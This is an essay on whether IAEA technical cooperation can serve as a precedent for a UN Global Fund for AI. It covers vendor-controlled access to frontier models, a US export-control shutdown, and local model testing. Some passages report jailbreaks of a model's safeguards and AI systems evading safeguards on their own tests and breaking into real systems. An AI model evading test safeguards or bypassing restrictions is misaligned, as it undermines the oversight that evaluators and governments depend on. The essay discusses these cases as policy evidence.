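# Where nuclear technical cooperation fails as a precedent for funding AI capacity, and what still transfers

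## What does nuclear technical cooperation do, and why is it held up as a model for AI funding?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its technical cooperation programme supplies member states, mostly poorer ones, with equipment, experts and training. For example, it may provide a hospital with a radiotherapy machine or help a water authority date its groundwater. Recipient states commit to following the Agency's safety standards when they use this assistance.

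People who want the United Nations to fund artificial intelligence (AI) in developing countries sometimes point to this arrangement as a precedent. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data, computing power and institutions in countries with little of any of these. The Agency has spent more than sixty years providing a hazardous technology along with the means to use it safely, so perhaps an AI fund could do the same. Whether it could depends on what the Agency does and which features of nuclear technology make that possible.

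### The Agency's three jobs

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the Agency in December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. He wanted the nuclear powers to contribute fissile material to an international bank, which would release it for medicine, farming and electricity. The Agency's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force in July 1957, but the bank never became its main business. The Agency instead came to have three jobs, and much of the confusion about the nuclear precedent comes from treating them as one.

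One of the Agency's jobs is assistance, the technical cooperation just described. Another is safety, which means protecting people from radiation. The Agency publishes safety requirements and guides and helps states apply them. The remaining job is safeguards, the accounting and inspection used to check whether anyone is diverting material to weapons. Safety and safeguards can fail separately. A hospital that gives its patients twice the intended dose has a safety failure but no safeguards problem, while a state that secretly removes plutonium from a well-run reprocessing plant has a safeguards problem and may have no safety failure.

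Nuclear assistance has a mixed record. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) judges that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Quoting the political scientist Peter Lavoy, he adds that it also produced much of the system that now restrains them. Assistance began in the 1950s, over a decade before the main treaty meant to contain its dangers, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The programme is therefore a model for providing access and control together only in its mature form.

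### One machine, from request to first patient

Suppose a country has no radiotherapy and its health ministry wants its first machine. The steps in this hypothetical case are the usual ones.

Well before any equipment arrives, the government and the Agency agree on a country programme framework, a short statement of priorities for several years. The country's liaison officer then submits a project concept for the next two-year programme cycle. The request has to come through the government, so a hospital cannot apply by itself.

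Agency staff, including a radiotherapy specialist, then appraise the plan with the ministry. They check whether there is a building, or money for one, since the treatment room needs very thick concrete walls. They also check who will run the machine. Besides doctors and technologists, the hospital needs a medical physicist, who measures the beam and works out what dose a patient will get. Finally, they check whether the country has a radiation law and a regulator able to license and inspect the room. A plan can stall on this last point, but a weak regulator seldom ends it and is often a reason for a further project to strengthen the regulator. The Agency's 35-member Board of Governors approves the national projects as one programme, normally in November.

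Delivery takes years, and the machine comes late in the process. The future physicist trains abroad on a fellowship, and visiting experts check the shielding drawings. The Agency buys the machine. If it is a cobalt unit, which contains a highly radioactive source, the source should be shipped only after the national regulator has authorised the import. The physicist calibrates the beam before any patient is treated. The hospital can then join a postal audit that the Agency has run with the World Health Organization since 1969. Hospital staff irradiate small dosimeters to a stated dose and post them to an Agency laboratory near Vienna, where technicians measure the dose each dosimeter received.

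In this project it is hard to separate access from safety. A badly calibrated beam fails to cure some patients and injures others, and the same physicist prevents both with the same instruments. The ministry therefore has its own reasons to want the safety work, and would pay for most of it even if the Agency had set no conditions.

### What is binding, and on whom

The condition exists all the same, and it rests on a stack of texts.

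Article III.A.6 of the Statute authorises the Agency to set safety standards and to apply them to its own operations and to any operation that uses materials, services, equipment, facilities or information the Agency has made available. The Agency may apply the standards to a state's other nuclear activities only if the state asks.

Before approving a project under Article XI, the Board must consider its usefulness, the plans, funds and staff behind it, the adequacy of the proposed health and safety standards, and the special needs of poorer regions. The state must then sign an agreement in which it promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts the controls of Article XII. Article XII gives the Agency strong formal powers to examine the design of equipment, require the state to observe health and safety measures, and send inspectors. If the state does not correct a breach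 within a reasonable time, the Agency may suspend the assistance and take the equipment back. Article XII is titled "Agency safeguards" but also covers health and safety, which has made it harder for later writers to keep the two apart.

Article III.C also bars the Agency from making assistance subject to political, economic, military or other conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. The Agency may require safety measures, because the Statute provides for them, but it may not require a recipient to have a government friendly to a donor.

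Articles XI and XII were written with reactors and their fuel in mind, and the Agency still concludes a separate project agreement for those. A radiotherapy unit goes through a simpler process. In 1979 the Board issued revised guiding principles and operating rules for technical assistance (INFCIRC/267). Under these rules, the Agency assists governments that request it, for peaceful purposes only, and its safety standards apply to the operations it assists. The rules also provide for a Revised Supplementary Agreement, which a state signs once and which then covers its later projects. This agreement binds the government to apply the Agency's safety standards and measures to any operation that uses the assistance. It covers later revisions of the standards, so a government that signed in the 1980s must comply with the current version.

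The standards bind the Agency in its own operations. They bind a recipient state only by agreement, and only for the operations that the Agency assists. If a private clinic buys the same machine commercially, the agreement does not cover it, and the clinic is bound only by national law. That law may well copy the Agency's standards, since many states do so voluntarily. The manufacturer is not a party to the agreement, so its duties come from the purchase contract and the law of the countries where it sells.

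The Agency has the right to repossess equipment, but it is unlikely to use that right on a hospital project because no official wants to remove a country's only cancer machine. Its leverage comes earlier, in the months between promising the machine and shipping it.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

In September 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that Guterres had appointed, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", meaning a minimum capacity in every region to understand AI, adapt models to local needs and take part in international work on it. In the same month UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. They did not create the fund, but the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records that they requested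 options for voluntary financing that would take the advisory body's idea into account.

Guterres answered in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the General Assembly with the reference A/79/966. It remains the fullest account of what the Fund is for. Guterres sorts countries there into five tiers of AI maturity, from tier 0, "AI nascent", to tier 4, "AI developers". The Fund would work mainly at the bottom. With an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, it would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years, help some of them towards tier 2, and then close. Grants would follow proposals, and independent technical panels would assess them. The money would buy what the report calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", made up of:

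- skills, from coding courses to training for officials;
- compute, meaning a small amount of local computing power with cloud services on top;
- data, especially data sets in local languages;
- models, mostly open ones that local developers can adapt;
- a national AI strategy, which 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024;
- international collaboration.

The definition of this minimum capacity mentions safety only in a phrase about the conditions for "impactful and safe experimentation with AI", not as a separate item. Some safety work could fit under other headings. Guterres wants regulators and officials to learn enough to write sensible laws and risk guidelines, and he cites with approval a German training course in which officials draft impact-assessment tools and procurement rules. A government could also spend its skills money on people who test models, but no part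 of the plan requires it to. The United Nations report repeatedly uses the word "evaluation", but always in the aid agency's sense of checking whether a project worked and whether people used more AI afterwards.

The omission is more striking when compared with the advisory body's recommendation of September 2024. Its list of what the fund should make available included tools for benchmarking and testing models, and solutions for governance and safety. By July 2025 these had dropped out of the core list, and Guterres gives no reason. They may have been cut only for brevity, but the remaining items are the ones a ministry of economic development would choose.

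The tiers also put legal frameworks after technical capacity. On the path to tier 1, a country acquires computing, data, skills, reusable models and a national AI centre. Legal frameworks for privacy, security and accountability appear on the path to tier 3, and frameworks that "manage existing and emerging risks" appear on the path to tier 4. By then the Fund would have finished its work. In the radiotherapy project, by contrast, the regulator has to be in place before the source enters the country.

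The plan does have a mechanism that could include a safety condition. Guterres proposes to tie some grants to results, following the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as countries reach agreed targets. His sample milestones, given in a passage on debt relief, are computing infrastructure, numbers of trained professionals and a national strategy. Adding a working test laboratory to that list would not require redesigning the mechanism. His models, which also include vaccine bonds and an airline ticket charge, come from global health. The report does not mention the IAEA, and other people suggested the nuclear precedent.

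### Where the Fund stood after Bridgetown

Guterres kept to the same list in the following months. In his February 2026 speech in New Delhi (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*), he set a target of $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". In a separate passage, he described safety as something governments should require of AI everywhere. In July, he promised to present recommendations for the Fund soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

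Barbados and the United Nations then held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and had left military AI off the agenda. At the summit, Guterres urged states to work out a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within one year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that countries could build their own safety institutions around it.

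In their closing appeal, the Bridgetown Call to Action, the hosts urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that AI runs on, according to Xinhua. The appeal contains no firm financial commitments. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the Fund is still looking for about $3 billion in first pledges and that the declaration names no donor. Guterres, the Fund's sponsor, leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026).

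Only the rhetoric about the Fund changed between New Delhi and Bridgetown. In New Delhi the Fund was an answer to unequal access. In Bridgetown Guterres described countries' capacity to manage AI's risks as deeply unequal, and *Advierten que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* (2026), on the Spanish-language site masquenoticiasblog, presents the Fund as his proposal for closing that gap. That is much closer to the nuclear pairing. But the practical safety measures, such as common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for each country to put these into practice, belong to the framework he wants states to negotiate. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) likewise lists the ability to test AI locally among the summit's aims and mentions the Fund separately. The UN has not stated any safety component for the proposed Fund or any funding for the proposed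 safety framework.

### Why access and safety might belong together

The case for joining them is a good one, and it does not need the nuclear comparison to get started.

AI reaches poorer countries with or without a fund, through telephones, office software and cloud contracts. In a video message at Bridgetown, Microsoft president Brad Smith conceded that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he also said its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. Faster spread would bring more AI to countries that have little means of checking it. Gill illustrated this with figures from the World Development Report 2026, which show that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which handle cyberattacks and similar emergencies, and low-income countries have six.

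A recipient also cannot rely solely on tests done elsewhere. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the summit that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung. A model that refuses dangerous requests or gives sound medical advice in English may not do so in Bajan or Setswana. It has to be tested in each language, and the people best placed to do that live where the language is spoken. Guterres has warned that many countries lack the expertise to assess AI systems at all, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*.

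If a donor pays for access but leaves this out, the recipient has to take the supplier's word for the technology. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a broader point, which 谭 (2026) reported for China's state news agency in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. She called safety and inclusion inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people. She also told the summit that Barbados should have an emergency switch for the AI it buys, as a condition of purchase. The recipient would impose this condition on the supplier, which is the reverse of how the IAEA's condition works.

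There is also a political argument for tying safety rules to assistance. Poorer states have reason to suspect that safety rules from abroad are meant to hold them back. They are more likely to accept a rule that comes with the technology, the training and a salary for the person who applies it. Under the supplementary agreement, a government accepts the safety standards as part of getting assistance it requested.

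The pairing fits some kinds of AI safety better than others. In radiotherapy, the same skill makes the machine both useful and safe. This is also true of testing a diagnostic model on local patients or checking a chatbot in the local language, and a health ministry gains directly from both. But measuring whether a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could help someone attack a power grid is expensive, specialised work that mostly benefits people outside the country that does it. A small state might reasonably decline to spend its grant that way. The argument for joint delivery is therefore strong for local testing and incident response, but much weaker for the dangers that dominated the news in 2026.

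### A comparison usually made about inspection

Most people who have called for an "IAEA for AI" wanted it to oversee AI rather than provide technical cooperation. Vermeer cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who suggested in 2023 that a body like the IAEA oversee AI development. The idea came back in September 2026, when the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. Neither the United States nor China was on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Head Topics reported that the number of states had risen to 32 by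 the time of Bridgetown.

The signatories call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They call on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They call on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

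The appeal's text does not mention the IAEA. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the comparison himself. He applied it to the proposed institution, with its standards and verification. The part of the appeal that resembles technical cooperation is its demand for scientific capacity in all regions, and nobody seems to have applied the nuclear comparison to that demand.

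Critics of the comparison have also focused on inspection. They object that AI offers inspectors nothing like enriched uranium to weigh and seal, or that states will not open their most valuable laboratories to foreigners. These objections may rule out an inspectorate without ruling out an aid programme. An inspectorate fails if it cannot count what it is supposed to count, but a programme that teaches a hospital to test its diagnostic software does not need to count anything. An aid programme may also fail for reasons that would not affect an inspectorate, such as a course that is out of date before the students finish it. Each criticism therefore has to be checked again before anyone uses it against assistance.

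### How a precedent fails

A historical model usually fails because some feature that made it work the first time is missing the second time, and nobody had noticed that the feature mattered. To catch such gaps, Vermeer takes four technologies whose governance people have proposed copying for AI and scores each on features that shaped the outcome. He restricts the comparison to generative AI, and he scores genetic engineering as it stood in 1975, when biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed on limits for their own experiments.

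| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Nuclear technology is the only one in the table with a "yes" in every row. Vermeer concludes that the nuclear model may suit AI that threatens serious and broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. He thinks the model has limited application where no such assets exist. As a warning, he cites the American government's failed attempt to control the export of encryption software and mathematical knowledge.

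He drew up these features with control in mind, so they need adapting before they can be applied to aid. The risks, for example, justify an inspector's intrusion, but in an aid programme they matter because the recipient fears the same accident as the donor and so takes the safety condition seriously. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of the nuclear ones. That is less true now, since the signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish appeal could point to AI systems that had recently evaded the safeguards on their own tests and broken into real-world systems. But these risks come from frontier AI, and a ministry that wants help with crop forecasts may not fear them enough to change what it does.

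The barriers to using AI and nuclear technology also differ. Vermeer says both have an extremely high threshold of technology and expertise, which is right for building a frontier model but not for using one. A country without radiotherapy cannot improvise a cobalt unit, so it needs the Agency or a similar patron and has reason to accept the Agency's terms. A country without AI can often download a capable model for free, and the United Nations report recommends open models to poorer countries because they are cheap to adapt. Countries will have less reason to accept terms attached to something they can get elsewhere, though the Fund would also offer things they cannot download, such as chips, electricity and trained staff.

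Physical assets matter to an aid programme because someone can withhold them. The supplier keeps the radioactive source until the regulator is ready, which gives the promise in the supplementary agreement some force. How far anything in AI can serve the same purpose depends on how easily it can be copied, so the answer differs for chips and software.

The radiotherapy project also depended on four conditions that Vermeer's table omits because an inspectorate can do without them. Physicists had agreed on what a dose was and how to measure it, so the Agency could audit a hospital by post. The machine stayed much the same for years after the physicist came home from her fellowship. Rich states had a reason of their own to keep paying. The hospital ran the machine itself, under a licence from its own government, and the manufacturer had no say in how it was used after the sale. In contrast, a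 company that supplies AI over the internet keeps the model on its own servers, and can change it or switch it off after the ministry has signed.

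## Does it matter that companies, not states, hold the most capable AI?

The IAEA's Statute lets it broker transfers of nuclear material, services and equipment between member states, on terms that all parties, including the Agency, sign. It does not make reactors or enrich uranium itself. When Jamaica converted its research reactor from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium in 2015, the United States supplied the new fuel under an agreement with Jamaica and the Agency. The American government could promise that uranium because it controlled a stock of it, but it could not promise a frontier AI model in the same way, because companies own those models.

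But private firms also make a lot of nuclear equipment. Radiotherapy machines usually come from commercial manufacturers, and the Agency buys them much as any other customer would. Westinghouse, a private company, designs power reactors. Before it can export one from the United States, the American government must have a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license the export, and the buyer's government must give assurances about peaceful use. Either the company or the American government can still block the sale, but the buyer knows in advance whose consent it needs and under which law.

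Private ownership therefore can't be the whole difference. It is more useful to ask who can grant or refuse access to a technology, and whether they can later withdraw that access.

### Who built the notable models of 2025

The best recent count of notable AI models is in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists and experts. Institutions in the United States produced 59 in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, so the two leading countries produced 88 per cent of the total. Private firms produced 91 per cent. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so these figures probably understate the concentration among the most capable models. The panel finds that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

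The Agency is used to concentration in a few countries, since only about a dozen states enrich uranium. The 91 per cent figure is less familiar to it. The panel concludes that many decisions about safeguards, release and access "sit inside private firms". It also compares types of model by how much control outsiders have. With proprietary models, which the developer keeps to itself, outsiders have none and the developer has the greatest ability to prevent misuse, though the panel considers even that insufficient at present. These two findings are connected, because a company that can refuse service to a criminal can refuse it to a health ministry by the same means.

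Three cases from 2026 show who used that power and on what grounds.

### Mythos Preview and the hundred-million test

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the general public. Anthropic instead offered it to members of a programme for defending important software, described in *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners were eleven American organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover this.

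On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and that the company looked for partners whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of these organisations, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

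That is a sensible rule for a company that can vet only so many applicants, but a small state will rarely meet it. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 inhabitants, so no national utility there could come near the threshold. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, has to consider the special needs of poorer regions when it approves a project. Barbados still benefits indirectly. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and when a company patches widely used software, Barbadian banks get the patch too. But none of the partners has a reason to scan a tax system written for one government.

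Access has since widened, and the price has fallen by about two-thirds. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the successor costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, and security teams and life scientists can apply for it through verification programmes. Anthropic still decides who passes. It also keeps users' data for 30 days by default, so that it can monitor for misuse. (It plans an alternative in which the data stay on the customer's own systems.)

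The 30-day rule is a safety condition, since the recipient must accept it to get the technology, and there may be good reasons for it. But the supplier sets this rule, whereas governments that accept the IAEA's safety standards belong to the organisation that sets them. A foreign ministry that wants Mythos must let an American company hold its requests for a month.

### GPT-6 Astra, one model with several doors

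OpenAI sells one model on different terms to different customers. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

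OpenAI released Astra anyway, in stages. A limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, and paying customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI first admitted only a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. In November it added a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for a limited number of customers in another tier, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports.

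Customers who use the publicly available service also accept conditions. OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. It warns that its monitors may stop legitimate work by mistake, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops. If a ministry had built a public service on direct calls to the model, the service would fail without its staff having any say in the decision.

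Some governments do get the stronger tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. Poland's computer emergency team, for example, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. The manufacturer issued fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already seen.

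This is close to a good technical cooperation project, in which a national team uses a powerful tool and the result protects people elsewhere. It also depended on Polish staff who could direct the work and check the findings on real equipment. The announcement is about NATO and Europe, so it doesn't show OpenAI's full list of customers, but every government body it names belongs to an alliance or a country that the United States has its own reasons to protect. A poor country with no incident response team would struggle to qualify on either skilled staff or strategic importance to the United States.

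### Eighteen days in June

A company set the limit in the first two cases, but a government did so in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) give the following sequence of events.

- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards.
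- 12 June, 5.21 p.m. Washington time: Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.
- 26 June: The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.
- 30 June: The government lifted the controls on both models.
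- 1 July: Fable 5 came back for users worldwide. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, domestic and foreign.

News reports agree on the main points. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, attributed the order to the Commerce Department. Fortune (2026) reported the restoration and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reported that Lutnick told the company in his letter of 30 June that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

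Anthropic and the American government disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including a Chinese one, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also says the directive came without specific reasons, so an outsider can't easily judge. Who was right hardly matters to a customer abroad. A hospital that used Fable lost it on a Friday evening because of a dispute between an American company and the American government, in which neither the hospital nor its own government had any part.

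Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout, so a ministry that had stayed on an older model noticed nothing. That makes the episode look less alarming, but the order applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the same order by cutting off the rest of the world and keeping its American customers. Washington would then have faced much less pressure to settle the matter within three weeks.

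Being a US ally gave no protection either. The order also shut out Australia's security agencies, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, thinks this was a mistake and wants priority access for America's closest intelligence partners. That would help Australia but not Kenya or Barbados, which would have to wait longer if capacity or licences were short. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) presents the shutdown as a lesson for American developers, whose main products the government can suspend with little warning until Congress acts. A foreign aid programme built on those products carries the same risk.

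### Testing by invitation

A country that cannot control a model might at least want to test it before relying on it. Here too much depends on permission.

The best-known AI safety institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the American government, the British institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Most countries have no such agreement. The United Nations panel observes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that companies largely design the tests they have to pass. It wants AI to be assessed independently, as medicines and aircraft are.

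Poorer countries can do some testing without a company's permission. Anyone with a paid account can put medical questions to a model in Setswana and have a doctor mark the answers. Testers do need permission to test a model before release, test it with its safeguards switched off, or examine its internal workings. Evaluators need that access to estimate how much a model could help an attacker, but they hardly need it to find out whether the model gives good advice on malaria. Local testing is what a poor country has most reason to want, and the lack of an agreement harms it least, although a company can still suspend an account if it mistakes the testers for attackers.

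When developers do grant deeper access, they tend to grant it to those with bargaining power. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised the American government early access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the official evaluators, and a large allocation of computing power for government testing. The government had bargaining power because it had just switched off the company's main product and could do so again.

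The European Union has a different kind of bargaining power, which it has written into law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, without always needing the company's invitation. For these evaluations it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

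The Commission's power depends on a market of about 450 million people that no large AI company wants to lose. A developer can largely avoid that power by keeping a model out of Europe. Other countries may benefit if a company makes a change for the Commission and applies it everywhere, but they cannot require that, and European evaluators have little reason to test in Setswana. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. Barbados alone could not credibly threaten to deny access. A regional bloc might be able to, if its members were willing to go without a product while they bargained.

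Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, proposes a way round the problem of size. In an article for PassBlue, a news site that covers the United Nations, he argues that the UN works only on what he calls the demand side of AI, helping countries receive the technology and cope with its effects, and has no presence where companies build, test and release it. He asks why the other 191 UN members shouldn't also get assurance about a model before release if two governments can. He suggests a small permanent evaluation unit, built from existing UN bodies such as its International Computing Centre. The laboratories would extend to this unit the voluntary agreements they already have with the British and US governments.

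Accascina uses the IAEA as his precedent, but it fits badly. He has in mind the Agency's inspectors, who work inside nuclear facilities and so reassure countries that have no such facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors must have access to all nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons. But the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspection only voluntarily, at civilian sites they choose, and no international inspector examines the work of an American or Chinese weapons laboratory. If frontier AI companies correspond to anything in the nuclear world, they correspond to the places where the Agency has the least access.

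His practical proposal does not depend on the precedent. The unit would be cheap, and the results could go to governments that now receive none. Companies might agree because they want customers outside Britain and America to trust them, as Accascina argues, and because one UN evaluation is less trouble than dozens of national ones. But they could also withdraw whenever the results embarrassed them. That may be tolerable when the purpose is assistance, because a finance ministry deciding whether to buy a model also learns something from a company's refusal.

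### Buying, bargaining and accepting gifts

A Global Fund for AI could not ask its members to supply frontier models, so it would have to buy access, bargain for better terms or accept access as a gift.

Buying is the simplest, and for most of what Guterres has in mind it would be enough. Teaching officials to code or summarising crop reports does not require Mythos. Where a company restricts a model, money alone does not help, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose those customers by vetting them. Even with an ordinary model, the Fund would be paying for a service and would have nothing left when the payments stopped. (Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a country that already holds a copy, although that causes safety problems of its own.)

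A fund could bargain with AI companies in ways that a single ministry cannot. If it bought on behalf of forty governments, it could ask a company for notice before withdrawing a model, a say in where their data is stored, and permission to test its models without having their accounts closed.

The same contract would include the emergency switch that Mia Mottley wants as a condition of purchase. She also wants AI laboratories to pay for the damage if one of their agents (AI systems that act on their own) breaks into a Barbadian bank, according to Berliner Zeitung.

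The right to switch off is easy to grant when a government uses a hosted model, because the government can stop sending it requests. It is harder when the model is built into another company's product, such as a bank's fraud filter or a hospital's records system, because the government may not know that the model is there or what else will fail without it. The contract would have to require the seller to list the AI components and show that the product still works, perhaps more slowly, with those components turned off. A supplier could meet these terms, and a large buyer could insist on them.

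But Mottley's switch would not have helped anyone in June, when customers needed a way to keep a service running after Washington had ordered it off. No purchase contract can guarantee that, because a company has to obey its government whatever it has promised abroad. The contract can at most require the supplier to have a substitute ready. A condition of purchase also would not stop the agent that robs the bank, because Barbados probably never bought that agent. For that case, Mottley needs her other demand, about liability, and a court that an American company would obey.

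Gifts are the most tempting of the three, because companies can afford to be generous. Anthropic's $100 million in credits for a single programme, Glasswing, equals a tenth of the smaller version of the Fund that Guterres proposed. Credits are worth less than they look, because the donor counts them at its own list price, which may be well above what the service costs to run. Mythos-class prices fell by two-thirds within the year, so $100 million would now buy about three times as much use.

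The United Nations panel suggests that cheaper access and computing credits may help local developers. It also warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over standards, safeguards and how well the systems suit local needs. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, thinks these positions conflict. He argues that if the Fund depends on money, models, computing power or training from the dominant firms, it may strengthen the dependence it is meant to reduce. He also thinks building at home would not necessarily end this dependence, because a locally owned data centre may still run on Nvidia chips, Microsoft or Amazon cloud services and OpenAI models.

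McNeil is right about the risk, but it varies by gift. Chips and trained people stay in the country after the donor loses interest, but credits expire. By then, local staff have written their software around the donor's model and would have to pay to keep it running. A fund could reasonably accept chips and training but limit credits.

The conflict of interest is harder to deal with. Suppose the Fund pays for a laboratory in Accra that tests models in local languages, and the laboratory runs on credits from a company whose model does badly. Even if the company threatens no one, the staff will see that a harsh report might lose them the credits. The American government also gets computing power for testing from Anthropic, but unlike a small laboratory, it can pay for its own if it has to. The obvious remedy is to fund testing with money that doesn't come from vendors, which would be affordable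 because local testing costs far less than the access itself. Guterres's plan doesn't separate testing money from vendors' contributions.

Commercial interests also shaped nuclear assistance. In the 1950s the United States helped other countries pay for research reactors partly to win markets for American manufacturers. But the IAEA could also accept offers from the Soviet Union, Britain or Canada, and its safety staff did not depend on Westinghouse for their dosimeters.

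### Host states can compel firms, mostly to stop

A defender of the nuclear precedent can fairly reply that the June suspension proved an AI company is no more independent of its government than a reactor vendor is. On this view, if the US government can cut off the whole world's access to a model in an evening, then a state does control access, and the Fund should negotiate with the United States and China as the Agency has always negotiated with its suppliers.

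The American government treated Fable 5 as an export that needed a licence, as it does a reactor. Private ownership of AI also doesn't prevent a willing state from buying access from its own companies and donating it to the Fund, as it might donate a scanner.

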